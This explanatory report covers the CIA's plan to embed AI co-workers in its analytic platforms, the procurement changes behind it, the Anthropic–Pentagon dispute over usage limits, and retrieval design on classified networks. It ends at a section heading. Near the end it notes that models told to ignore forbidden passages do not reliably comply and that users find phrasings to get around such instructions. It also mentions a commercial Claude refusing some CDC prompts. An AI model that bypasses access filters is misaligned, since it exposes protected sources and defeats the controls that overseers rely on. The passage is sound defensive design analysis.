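# The CIA's plan to put AI co-workers into all its analytic platforms

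## What the CIA announced and what its analysts do

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) is the main foreign intelligence service of the United States. Its officers abroad recruit people who pass them secrets. Its analysts combine those secrets with satellite images, intercepted messages and public information, and tell the president and other policymakers what foreign governments are doing and may do next. On 9 April 2026 the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that within a couple of years all the software its analysts use for this work would contain "AI co-workers", assistants similar to ChatGPT or Claude but working on classified material. The assistants are meant to help analysts draft, check and sort, while people continue to make the important decisions.

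The CIA has not published a description of the system, and nearly everything publicly known about it comes from that one speech and the press coverage of it.

### The speech of 9 April 2026

Ellis spoke in Washington at a summit run by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on technology and national security. SCSP's own record of the event, *AI+ Intelligence*, lists 13 sessions and more than 700 attendees from government, industry, universities and allied countries. Ellis is the CIA's deputy director, its second-in-command. According to the agency, the deputy director helps the director manage intelligence collection, analysis, covert action, counterintelligence and relations with foreign services. Ellis therefore had the authority to make the promise, but the speech itself did not order or fund the work.

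Politico's report, reposted by the blog Simple News Channel, quotes the promise most fully. Ellis said that "within the next couple of years" the agency would have "AI co-workers built into all of the agency's analytic platforms". He described them as "a kind of classified version of generative AI" (AI that produces new text, images or other material on request) that would help analysts with "basic tasks". Taken literally, "couple" puts the deadline around the spring of 2028, but the word is often used loosely.

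Politico lists three tasks for the AI: drafting key judgments (the main conclusions at the head of an analytic paper), testing conclusions, and spotting trends in the information the CIA brings in from abroad. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, but it would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and "compare drafts against tradecraft standards". It would also help with triage, sorting incoming material by how urgently a person should see it. The "tradecraft standards" are almost certainly the analytic standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, the rules on sourcing, uncertainty, alternatives and objectivity that US intelligence assessments have to meet.

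"Basic" fits editing for clarity, but it is an odd word for drafting key judgments, which may be the only part a busy official reads. Politico's reporter seems to have noticed this too, and wrote that the tasks span the core elements of intelligence analysis.

The obvious reason for the plan is speed, and Politico's account also cites rigour. SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, the host's write-up of the day, describes a longer-term shift meant to free officers from routine data sifting so they can spend their time on critical thinking, mentoring and high-stakes judgment. Ellis also presented the agency's embrace of AI as a response to the White House, which wants federal agencies to adopt the technology quickly, and to China, which he said had been nowhere near the United States in technological innovation five to ten years ago but had since caught up a good deal.

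The only number he gave for the agency's work so far was 300 AI projects in 2025. Politico reported that the CIA tested 300 projects, such as processing large datasets and translating languages, while Defense One put the number at "more than 300". Nobody has said how many of the projects worked, how many are now in daily use by officers, or how many involved analysis. Ewbank (2024), in a paper for the Aspen Institute, had already described the CIA using AI to triage, translate and transcribe material for analysts. The April promise is new in applying AI to writing and in covering all of the agency's analytic platforms.

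Ellis said the agency would ensure that "human beings are the ones making key decisions". A longer version of the Defense One story, Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), says humans would still be "looped into the process", which is a weaker assurance because a person can be in the loop and decide very little. Ellis also said that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, that officers would manage teams of AI agents within ten years, and that no company would dictate how the agency lawfully used its technology.

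### From a source to a policymaker's desk

Politico calls the CIA the analytic hub of US intelligence, while Defense One says it primarily gathers intelligence from human sources overseas. Both are right, because the agency's Directorate of Operations recruits and handles sources, and its Directorate of Analysis works out what the information means. In *AI and Expertise*, an article for the CIA's journal, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin calls these two jobs sensing and sense-making. Martin argues that policymakers delegate both because they can't sit in on another government's deliberations or look at an enemy's missiles themselves.

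A fictional case shows how the jobs fit together. A case officer, who recruits and handles sources for the CIA, works in a coastal country that disputes an island with its neighbour. One of the officer's sources, a clerk at the port authority, says that the navy has reserved every berth in the eastern basin for three weeks in March, and that a supervisor thinks it has to do with the island. The officer is doing collection, which means gathering information, whether from a clerk, an intercepted phone call or a satellite.

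The case officer writes up the conversation and sends it to headquarters. Colleagues there remove details that could identify the clerk and add notes on how the clerk knows (the berths from the booking system, the island only from the supervisor) and how good the clerk's earlier information was. Then they issue it as a raw report, which is an account of what one source or sensor supplied, released before analysts have weighed it against other evidence. A raw report can accurately record what the clerk said and still be false, because the supervisor may have been guessing or the clerk may be working for the other side.

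The next morning the report reaches an analyst who follows that navy. It arrives with a few hundred other items in an analytic platform, the software analysts use to search reporting, write assessments and have them reviewed. The other items include a satellite image of two supply ships in the eastern basin, an intercepted call in which a contractor complains about a dredging schedule, and a newspaper story about the navy's annual exercise. None of this settles the matter, which is normal. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, says that the information on any question worth an analyst's time comes in pieces that are incomplete, ambiguous and often contradictory. It quotes Michael Hayden, who led both the National Security Agency and the CIA, as saying, "If it were a fact, it wouldn't be intelligence."

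The analyst now has three explanations. The navy may be preparing its exercise, clearing the basin for dredging, or getting ready to move on the island. Dredging would explain the empty berths but not the supply ships. A landing would need troops, and no image shows any gathering. In a paper called a finished assessment, the analyst then weighs all the available sources and states conclusions for policymakers. The paper begins with the key judgments, each with a likelihood or a level of confidence. The main judgment here is, "The navy is likely preparing a larger exercise than last year's, and we have moderate confidence that it does not intend to land on the island in March."

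Other specialists on the region then review the draft, followed by a manager and an editor. One of them asks why it leaves out the dredging explanation, which the analyst had considered. Another points out that the draft presents the clerk's remark about the island as if the clerk had known it directly. The analyst fixes both problems, and the assessment goes to a State Department official who has to decide whether to warn the neighbouring government. She has ten minutes and reads the key judgments. The clerk's remark is now half a sentence, and she has no practical way to check it, so she depends on everyone who handled it before her.

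### Where the AI co-workers would come in

An AI co-worker is Ellis's name for a generative-AI assistant built into that analytic platform. The assistant almost certainly runs on a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in answer to a request. The model builds its answer piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation of the text so far. This is why it can write a fluent paragraph about naval exercises in general. But it has no information about the clerk unless a person or another program gives it the clerk's report.

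An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a multi-step task. If an analyst asked about the port, a plain assistant would answer from whatever the analyst had given it. An agent could search two years of reporting for mentions of the eastern basin, open what it found, build a timeline and write the draft from that. Ellis did not say whether a co-worker would be a plain assistant or an agent. He said teams of agents were ten years away, which suggests that the co-workers will start as something simpler, but agents are already common in commercial software and the CIA may adopt them sooner.

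No official has shown an AI co-worker in use, so the right-hand column below is inferred from the tasks' names and applied to the fictional port.

| Task | Account that names it | What it could mean in the port case |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Defense One | Moving the clerk's report up the morning's queue |
| Spotting trends | Simple News Channel, Defense One | Connecting it with two earlier reports of cleared berths |
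| Drafting key judgments | Simple News Channel, Defense One | Proposing a first wording of the sentence about the exercise |
| Editing for clarity | Defense One | Cutting that sentence from forty words to twenty |
| Testing conclusions | Simple News Channel | Setting out the evidence for dredging, which the analyst had dropped |
| Comparing drafts with standards | Defense One | Marking the place where second-hand information reads as first-hand |

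The tasks in two of these rows overlap with what the human reviewers did in the example. An AI co-worker that did those tasks well would catch the same faults before a colleague had to spend time on them, but the colleague might then read less carefully.

The best-known failure of such a system is hallucination, in which the model writes a statement that its sources do not support as smoothly as the ones they do. In the port case, a draft might cite a second raw report that does not exist. A reviewer who looked for that report would quickly find the error. The draft might also turn one clerk into "port officials", or "a supervisor thinks" into "the navy intends". These errors are harder to catch because the cited report is real and is about the right port, so a reviewer would have to reread it alongside the draft to see that the draft overstates it.

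*The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* gives a reason to expect trouble here. According to the article, generative AI does passably when it has ample and certain sources, which intelligence questions lack. Language models have improved enormously since the article appeared in 2024, but the shortage of good sources comes from the subject itself. A better model may reason more carefully about one clerk's remark, but it can't supply a second source.

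### How the accounts of the speech differ

SCSP posted recordings of the summit without a transcript, so the public wording of the promise comes mainly from Politico and Defense One, which agree on the substance. The Government Executive version adds some detail, but one of the same reporters wrote it, so it isn't a third independent source.

Secondhand accounts of Ellis's remarks changed some details, mostly in small ways that matter. Ellis said "the next couple of years". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) and Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026) changed this to "within two years", a firmer deadline than he gave, while The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* used the looser "the next few years". The Decoder also changed "testing conclusions" to "verifying findings". Testing a conclusion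 means looking for evidence and reasoning that would undo it, whereas verifying a finding means establishing that it is true, which nobody can do at the time for most of what analysts write about. "Testing conclusions" is the Politico reporter's paraphrase, so Ellis's exact words for this task are not in print.

The accounts also disagree about how much people contributed to the first AI-generated report. SCSP's summary describes it as "AI-assisted," while Semafor reported that no humans were involved.

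A Legal Tech Monitor commentator adds the boldest claim, that automated agents are now scanning large streams of data and flagging patterns that humans would miss. That would mean part of the plan is already running, but Defense One reported the same function as something the tools *would* do. The commentator quotes nothing from Ellis to show that the agents are already in use, and the piece is enthusiastic throughout, calling the speech a "revelation", so it is poor evidence that the CIA has deployed anything.

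Some secondary coverage claims that the co-workers will help detect spies. That claim does not appear in the Politico text on Simple News Channel, either version of the Defense One story, or SCSP's summary. On the available record Ellis did not announce it, and only the recording could show whether he mentioned it in passing. The idea might have started with the headline of Politico's story, which survives in OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies*. The spies in that headline are the CIA's own sources, and helping an analyst make sense of their reports is a different job from finding a foreign spy in Washington. A quotation on the summit's page, SCSP's *AI+ Intelligence*, may have added to the confusion. It is about using AI to recruit sources, by finding people with the motivation, aptitude and access to help you. The CIA does have counterintelligence duties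 and may well use AI for them, but that would be a separate programme from the one Ellis described.

### What the CIA has not published

A reader who wanted to judge the plan would need several facts that the agency has kept to itself.

- **The models.** Ellis said the CIA wanted several suppliers. He didn't name the ones whose models the co-workers will use.
- **The budget**, either for the models or for the computers to run them on.
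- **The number of users.** "Our analysts" could mean everyone in the Directorate of Analysis or could stretch to other parts of the agency. How often they would be expected to use the tools is equally open.
- **Test results.** The agency has released no error rates, no comparison of drafts written with and without help, and no account of what happened when analysts tried a prototype, if they have.
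- **What "all" covers.** Analysts don't work only on secret networks. SCSP's summary of the summit mentions Osiris, a tool they use to sort through open sources, and Ewbank had already held it up in 2024 as an example of the CIA's use of AI. An unclassified system that the CIA shares with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, made the news in November 2026, when hackers broke into it, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, reported. Does the promise of a "classified version" of generative AI extend to platforms like these? What about software that several agencies share? Ellis didn't say.
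- **What "built into" means.** A chat window beside the draft would satisfy the phrase. So would a model that reads every sentence as the analyst types it. The second would influence the work far more.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a foreign service that knew which model the CIA used could study its weaknesses and write documents to exploit them. It's harder to see what an adversary would gain from knowing how many platforms "all" refers to or what share of analysts have tried the tools. Without such figures, nobody outside the agency could check a claim in 2028 that it had kept its promise.

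### The plan up to December 2026

The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, made the most substantial official statement since April at an Amazon Web Services summit in Washington on 30 June. In his prepared text, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026), he spoke of the agency's "widespread adoption of AI" and of giving new tools to "every officer in every position", but did not mention AI co-workers, analytic platforms or a date. Press coverage, such as *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), focused on his statement that the agency would take smart risks, experiment, and correct its course as it went, because no approach to new technology is free of risk.

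Ratcliffe also described infrastructure changes that are more useful for the plan. He said the CIA had turned its Directorate of Digital Innovation into a Directorate of Mission Systems, which has no offensive hacking or open-source work and concentrates on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. As part of the change, the agency is carrying out what he called a "data sprint" to standardise data across the agency, connect its separate holdings better and train officers to use the new capabilities. He didn't tie this to the co-workers, but they could hardly do without it. A model asked about the eastern basin can't use a report in a database it can't search, or one that another office filed under a different spelling of the port's name. The sprint was still under way in the summer, which suggests that some of the groundwork for "all" platforms remained to be done.

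Ratcliffe took a similar position to Ellis on who makes decisions. He said that good intelligence will always need good judgment and that "only people can decide which path to follow".

Ellis spoke publicly again on 8 September, at the Billington Cybersecurity Conference. Otto (2026), in *CIA’s Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates*, led with Ellis's account of how cyber intelligence had helped American special forces find and seize Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president.

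By early December 2026, eight months after the speech, nobody had publicly confirmed that an AI co-worker was running in any named analytic platform, even as a pilot. There was also no sign that the CIA had dropped or delayed the plan. The silence is weak evidence either way, because the agency rarely announces what software its analysts use, and by Ellis's timetable it has well over a year left.

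## Buying AI models and agreeing how they may be used

The CIA's old process for buying technology would probably have been too slow to deliver AI co-workers within a couple of years, as Ellis promised. In his June speech, Ratcliffe said that the agency used to take up to 24 months on average to buy new technology for agency-wide use, and then at least nine more to complete a security assessment. At that pace, a purchase that began on the day of Ellis's speech would have taken until January 2029. The agency has since changed how it buys technology. It also has to agree with its suppliers on what officers may do with the models. In 2026, a dispute over that question between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes Claude, went to two federal courts.

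### From a need to an approved tool

The CIA has not published its procedure for buying AI models, but the stages it mentions match ordinary federal practice. Suppose the office that follows the navy in the port case wants help with drafting. It first writes down what it needs, which procurement officers call a requirement. Instead of just "a drafting assistant", which is too vague, the office could ask for a tool that drafts from raw reports on the secret network, cites each one, and identifies second-hand statements as second-hand.

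Procurement officers then look for suppliers and vet them, checking who owns each company and whether a foreign government has influence over it. The contract sets the price, but for a language model it must also settle how much the supplier can see, how new versions are delivered and which uses the supplier forbids. Security staff test the system for ways it could leak secrets or let an outsider tamper with it. Finally, an official accepts the remaining risk and grants operating authority, which is permission to run the system on the agency's network.

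According to Ratcliffe, under the old process the agency assessed a product's security after acquiring it. By the time it found a problem, it might already have paid for something it couldn't install.

A security assessment also doesn't measure how well a model analyzes intelligence. It can show that the clerk's report will stay on the network, but the model might still turn "a supervisor thinks" into "the navy intends". Somebody has to add a test of analytic quality, preferably in the requirement, before the agency picks a supplier.

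On 9 February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced an Acquisition Framework meant to shorten the process from defining a requirement to receiving operating authority. It centralises the vetting of suppliers, so a company vetted for one office presumably need not be vetted again for another, and it simplifies the authorisation of IT systems. It also sets out ways to bring in prototypes quickly and to modernise core systems. The announcement is only a few paragraphs long and does not list the checks the agency shortened or dropped. Washington Technology's *CIA announces new acquisition framework to speed tech adoption* (2026) identifies the person in charge as Efstathia Fragogiannis, a procurement chief who came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

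Ratcliffe also described a new Office of Corporate Partnerships, a single point of access to the CIA for companies. He admitted that the agency had been hard to work with, partly because of its security requirements and partly because it hadn't coordinated its approaches to companies well. Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, wrote that the office had already engaged with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. The speech doesn't quite support that. Ratcliffe said that he himself had invited Elon Musk and the leaders of companies like Amazon, Google and Dell to the agency early in his tenure, which doesn't show that the CIA signed contracts with them.

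### What the purchasing figures count

The CIA now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months. Ratcliffe credited the changes with nearly 400 acquisitions in six months, which he said would previously have taken several years.

It is unclear whether the six-month goal includes the security assessment. The February announcement measured the time to operating authority, which suggests that it does. But Ratcliffe listed the old nine-month assessment separately and then didn't mention it again. If a nine-month assessment is still added to the six months, the total wait is 15 months.

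Nearly 400 acquisitions in half a year is about three every working day, so many of them were probably small or routine. A renewed software licence and a new language model would each count as one acquisition. Ratcliffe didn't say how many were for AI, how many had passed a security assessment or how many had reached the people who needed them. The number of acquisitions and the speed of delivery also don't show whether the tools work well.

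Under the old timetable, a model that an office chose in January 2024 would have reached analysts around October 2026, by which time its maker would have replaced it several times. Faster buying therefore gets officers better models, unless the agency saved the time by testing less. It has published nothing that would let outsiders check whether it did.

### One supplier or several

According to Government Executive, Ellis told the CIA's suppliers that the agency would spread its purchases across several vendors, and warned against letting "the whims of a single company" limit what it does with AI.

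Using a single supplier would be simpler, because the agency would negotiate one contract, connect one family of models to its databases, and train analysts to spot one set of faults. But that work also makes it harder to switch suppliers, a problem known as lock-in. Instructions that engineers have tuned to one model may work badly on another, and a supplier who knows this can raise its price or tighten its terms.

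Using several suppliers means more testing, which has to be repeated for each new model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin in the Anthropic case, describes this process at the Pentagon. Anthropic trains a new Claude model to replace the old one instead of updating it in place, as a company would with ordinary software. Before each new model goes into use, the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host it test its security, give it prompts that mimic real work, and compare its answers with baselines from other models and from people. If the CIA did the same for three suppliers that each released three models a year, it would have to run nine rounds of testing a year. If each round took nine months, each supplier would have released two newer models before the agency approved the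 first.

Models also behave differently, even when they come from the same company. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency and its partners to fix this. A CIA analyst who follows chemical weapons could easily run into the same refusals. Differences in wording are harder to notice. One model might keep the port supervisor in the sentence while another drops him, and a reviewer used to the first model might not check for the omission.

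The case for several suppliers is still the stronger one, mainly because supply can stop suddenly. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by switching off both for every customer. Ten days later, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had lost access to Mythos 5. A second supplier helps in such a case only if its model is already installed and approved, because otherwise analysts wait six months or longer for a replacement.

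The CIA could use models from several makers and still depend on one company to run them. It plans to use a $1 billion incentive programme that Amazon has announced to help intelligence agencies move to the cloud, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026), and Amazon's cloud offers models from several makers. The companies are also tied to each other. The court docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* shows that Anthropic listed Google and Amazon Web Services as affiliates.

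### The limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic worked closely with the government before the dispute. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon (which the administration now calls the Department of War) used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Judge Lin's order describes three ways Anthropic restrains the commercial Claude: training the model to behave in certain ways, running safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and having customers agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov had much weaker safeguards, which recorded risk scores that Anthropic couldn't see and couldn't block anything.

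The usage policy for the Pentagon was also looser than the commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of AI to kill without a person in control.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered similar language to be included in every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until five o'clock on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production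 Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Lin later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company, including non-military work. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo justified the designation, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

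### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

In California, Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The statute in her case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found that Anthropic didn't meet this definition, and that the government had punished the company for criticising official policy and denied it a fair process.

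The other case went straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because it concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision, and on 25 September it ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in Pentagon systems as a security risk. The majority also rejected the constitutional arguments that Lin had accepted. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

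*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 20 November 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. According to the latest public information, this was the position at the start of December 2026.

| Measure | Legal position | Does it cover the CIA? |
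|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies | Lin ruled it unlawful and barred agencies that Anthropic had sued from carrying it out | Yes, by its wording |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' business with Anthropic | Lin set it aside | Only through shared contractors |
| Pentagon designation under the first law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Lin set it aside, and a related appeal is open | No |
| Pentagon exclusion under the 2018 law | In force, with a request for rehearing pending | No |

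The Pentagon may still keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, even though a different court has thrown out most of the rest.

### "Lawful use" against contractual limits

The government argues that Congress and the president, who are accountable to voters, set the limits on military force and surveillance, and that a company nobody elected shouldn't add its own. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. Michael gave a more practical reason. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call the company in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the limits. If he described the meeting correctly, this is the government's best point, since an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for an executive to answer the phone. *AFPI Responds to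 Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by a think tank that sides with the government, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates when a mission depends on the product.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic set the limits because it knew how its models fail, and that it was not questioning the military's expertise in running operations. Anthropic did not believe Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, it argued that AI can do things existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. If the law is out of date, a promise to follow it offers less protection. Amodei also said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

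Both sides made the limits sound stronger than they were. Lin found that they existed only in the contract. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't alter a model or shut it off once it is in place. The limits therefore don't give Anthropic a real veto, and they don't protect the public much, because Anthropic would learn of a breach only if somebody told it. The clause might still matter inside the government, where a lawyer or an inspector could cite it.

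The government's claims about sabotage changed during the case. Michael first said that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. The government's lawyers later argued that the danger was a poisoned new version. Any supplier could deliver one, and the lawyers conceded that Claude is no riskier as a technology than any other "black box" model. They argued that Anthropic was different because the Pentagon couldn't trust it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May suggested that this lack of trust, along with the unpredictability of AI, might be reason enough.

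The dispute is over whether the Pentagon can label a company a security risk after the company turns down a contract term, not whether it can choose another supplier. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Some in Congress seem to share this concern. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) mentions a defence bill, still in progress in July, that would forbid such designations of domestic companies.

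### What the dispute meant for the CIA

No public source establishes whether the CIA used Claude, or whether it stopped. Lin wrote that "intelligence agencies" had used it, without naming them.

If the CIA used Claude, Trump's order applied to it, because he addressed every federal agency. The six-month phase-out would have ended on 27 August, the same day Lin ruled. Her ruling doesn't clearly help the CIA, which is not on the list of defendants summoned in March. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California covered the "Defendant Agencies" and those acting with them.

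The Pentagon's designations don't bind the CIA, which is a separate agency. The designations could have affected the CIA through contractors that work for both. But the Justice Department told Lin's court that military contractors could keep using Claude for other federal work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. So a contractor could use Claude on a CIA project if the CIA allowed it.

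In practice, the government never broke with Anthropic completely. Amodei discussed Anthropic's Mythos model with White House officials on 17 April, and Lin cited news reports from around that time that the NSA had begun to deploy it. If the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, could use an Anthropic model weeks after the designation, the CIA probably had some freedom to use Anthropic's models too. But the NSA lost access in June, which suggests that no agency could rely on having it.

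Ellis's remarks about suppliers on 9 April are the clearest sign of the dispute. He made them the day after the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision. He didn't name Anthropic, but he very probably meant it. His remarks suggest that the CIA wants the same freedom that Hegseth demanded, although the agency hasn't published the usage terms of any of its AI contracts.

Anthropic's two limits would hardly have affected the AI co-workers. The Pentagon's version of the policy explicitly allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, and a key judgment about a foreign navy's exercise, for example, involves neither autonomous weapons nor surveillance of Americans. Trend-spotting comes closest to breaking a limit, if the data include a lot of information about Americans. Ellis may have been thinking more about limits that a supplier might add later, once analysts depend on its model.

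### Which companies supply classified work

Anthropic is the best-documented supplier of language models to US intelligence agencies, because its lawsuits made so much information public. Most of the evidence about its competitors concerns the military. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude across its classified systems. These tests may not lead to purchases, and Pentagon approval doesn't automatically clear a model for use at the CIA.

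Ellis said in February only that the CIA was entering partnerships with startups and industry leaders in AI and other fields, according to Bloomberg Government's *CIA Looks to Speed Up Access to New Tech In Race Against China* (2026). The four companies already mentioned are the most likely makers of the co-workers' models, since few American firms make models of that quality. A newcomer would also have to pass security vetting. Anthropic needed 18 months to get the Top Secret clearance that let it support classified projects, three times as long as the CIA now wants a whole purchase to take.

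## Running the models on classified networks

Once the CIA has bought a model, it has to run it on a network that neither the supplier nor the public internet can reach. When someone asks ChatGPT a question, the question goes to a data centre, where the company's computers work out the answer. An analyst can't send the clerk's report to a company that way, so the CIA has to install the model on the network that holds the report.

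A language model can run on a classified network because it is a file of weights, the numbers set during training that determine what text it produces. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running it takes racks of expensive chips, and on an isolated network the agency can't rent extra ones from the public cloud when every analyst logs in at eight in the morning.

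### What a "classified version" could be

Ellis's phrase could describe at least three designs. The simplest is an unchanged copy of a commercial model on an isolated network. The analyst pastes in a report and asks for a summary. The model could explain how navies generally use their ports, but it couldn't connect the clerk's report with an earlier one unless the analyst pasted in both.

Engineers could also train the copy further on secret material, such as ten years of assessments and the reports behind them. That changes the weights, so the model can then produce some of the material without anyone pasting it in. Or they could leave the weights unchanged and add retrieval, in which software finds stored documents and gives them to the model to answer from.

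| Design | Cost | Updating | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | Chips, installation, testing | Engineers swap in a new model once it has approval | Pasted text stays in the session and its log |
| Copy trained on secret material | The same, plus a new round of training for every new model | The model lacks new reports until the next round | Secrets enter the weights, and any user might draw them out |
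| Unchanged copy with retrieval | The same as for the plain copy, plus a search index and access controls | New reports are available within minutes, and engineers can swap models | A faulty filter can pass the model documents that the analyst may not see |

The CIA will probably use retrieval for most of the work because reports arrive all day, drafts need citations, and Ellis wants several suppliers, whose models would each need separate training. Training could still help a model learn the agency's abbreviations and house style, and a few thousand papers of low classification would be enough for that. The facts would still come from retrieval.

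The company that runs an AI model on a classified network is often not the one that made it. Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which supplied the secure software and the cloud. Fortune (2026) compared the model to a new warplane and the hosting companies' work to its radios and runways. In May 2026 the Pentagon agreed with other companies to put their AI on its networks at Impact Level 6, which covers information up to Secret, and Impact Level 7, which covers more sensitive material. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) lists seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, and the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* adds Oracle. These agreements cover only the Pentagon, but they show that several suppliers are willing to put their models on classified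 networks.

### One question, step by step

The CIA hasn't described how its platforms will handle a question, but companies' retrieval systems follow a common pattern, and a classified one would need the same parts with stricter checks. Suppose the analyst in the port case asks, "When else has the navy cleared the eastern basin, and what did it do next?"

1. The platform looks up the analyst's permissions. They include a clearance, such as Top Secret, and a list of compartments. A compartment is a body of material restricted to named people, usually to protect an especially sensitive source.

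2. The platform searches the reporting. Software has already cut every report into passages and turned each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It now does the same to the question and compares the lists, typically by the cosine of the angle between them. For lists *q* and *p* this is *q·p* / (|*q*| |*p*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The comparison can find "reserved every berth" even though the analyst typed "cleared". A keyword search runs alongside it, because embeddings are poor at exact strings such as hull numbers.

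3. Ordinary software compares the label on each document with the analyst's permissions and drops whatever the analyst may not see. It should do this before it picks the best matches. If it picks the best 20 passages and then removes 12, the model answers from eight, even though the analyst was entitled to other useful passages further down the list.

4. The platform sends the model the question, the permitted passages with their report numbers, and a standing instruction to answer only from those passages and cite them. The model writes its answer.

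5. Software checks that every report number in the answer belongs to a passage the model received. This catches an invented report, but not a real one that the answer overstates.

6. The platform labels the answer at least as restrictively as the most restricted passage behind it. It then logs the analyst's name, the time, the question, the documents, the version of the model and the answer. Investigators need this record after a leak, and managers need it to audit how analysts use the tool.

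The filter is the most important part for engineers to get right. One mistake is to give the model all the passages and tell it to ignore the forbidden ones. Models usually obey such instructions, but not reliably enough to protect a compartment, and users keep finding phrasings that get around them. Another mistake is to let the assistant log in to the databases under its own account, which can open everything, instead of the analyst's. Each database then answers the request as one from a trusted program, without checking the analyst's permissions.

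This second mistake gets easier to make as the number of databases grows. With three models and 40 databases, engineers who build a separate connector for each pair have to build and check 120 connectors. With a common standard, they need about 43, one for each model and each database. Edwards (2026) reports in *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption* that the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's counterpart to the CIA's analysts, has adopted such a standard, the Model Context Protocol. Kinney, the agency's chief AI officer, also said it had begun a 90-day sprint to build an agency-wide AI platform. Even with a common protocol, someone has to make sure that each database checks the analyst's rights.

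### How a summary can give away a compartment

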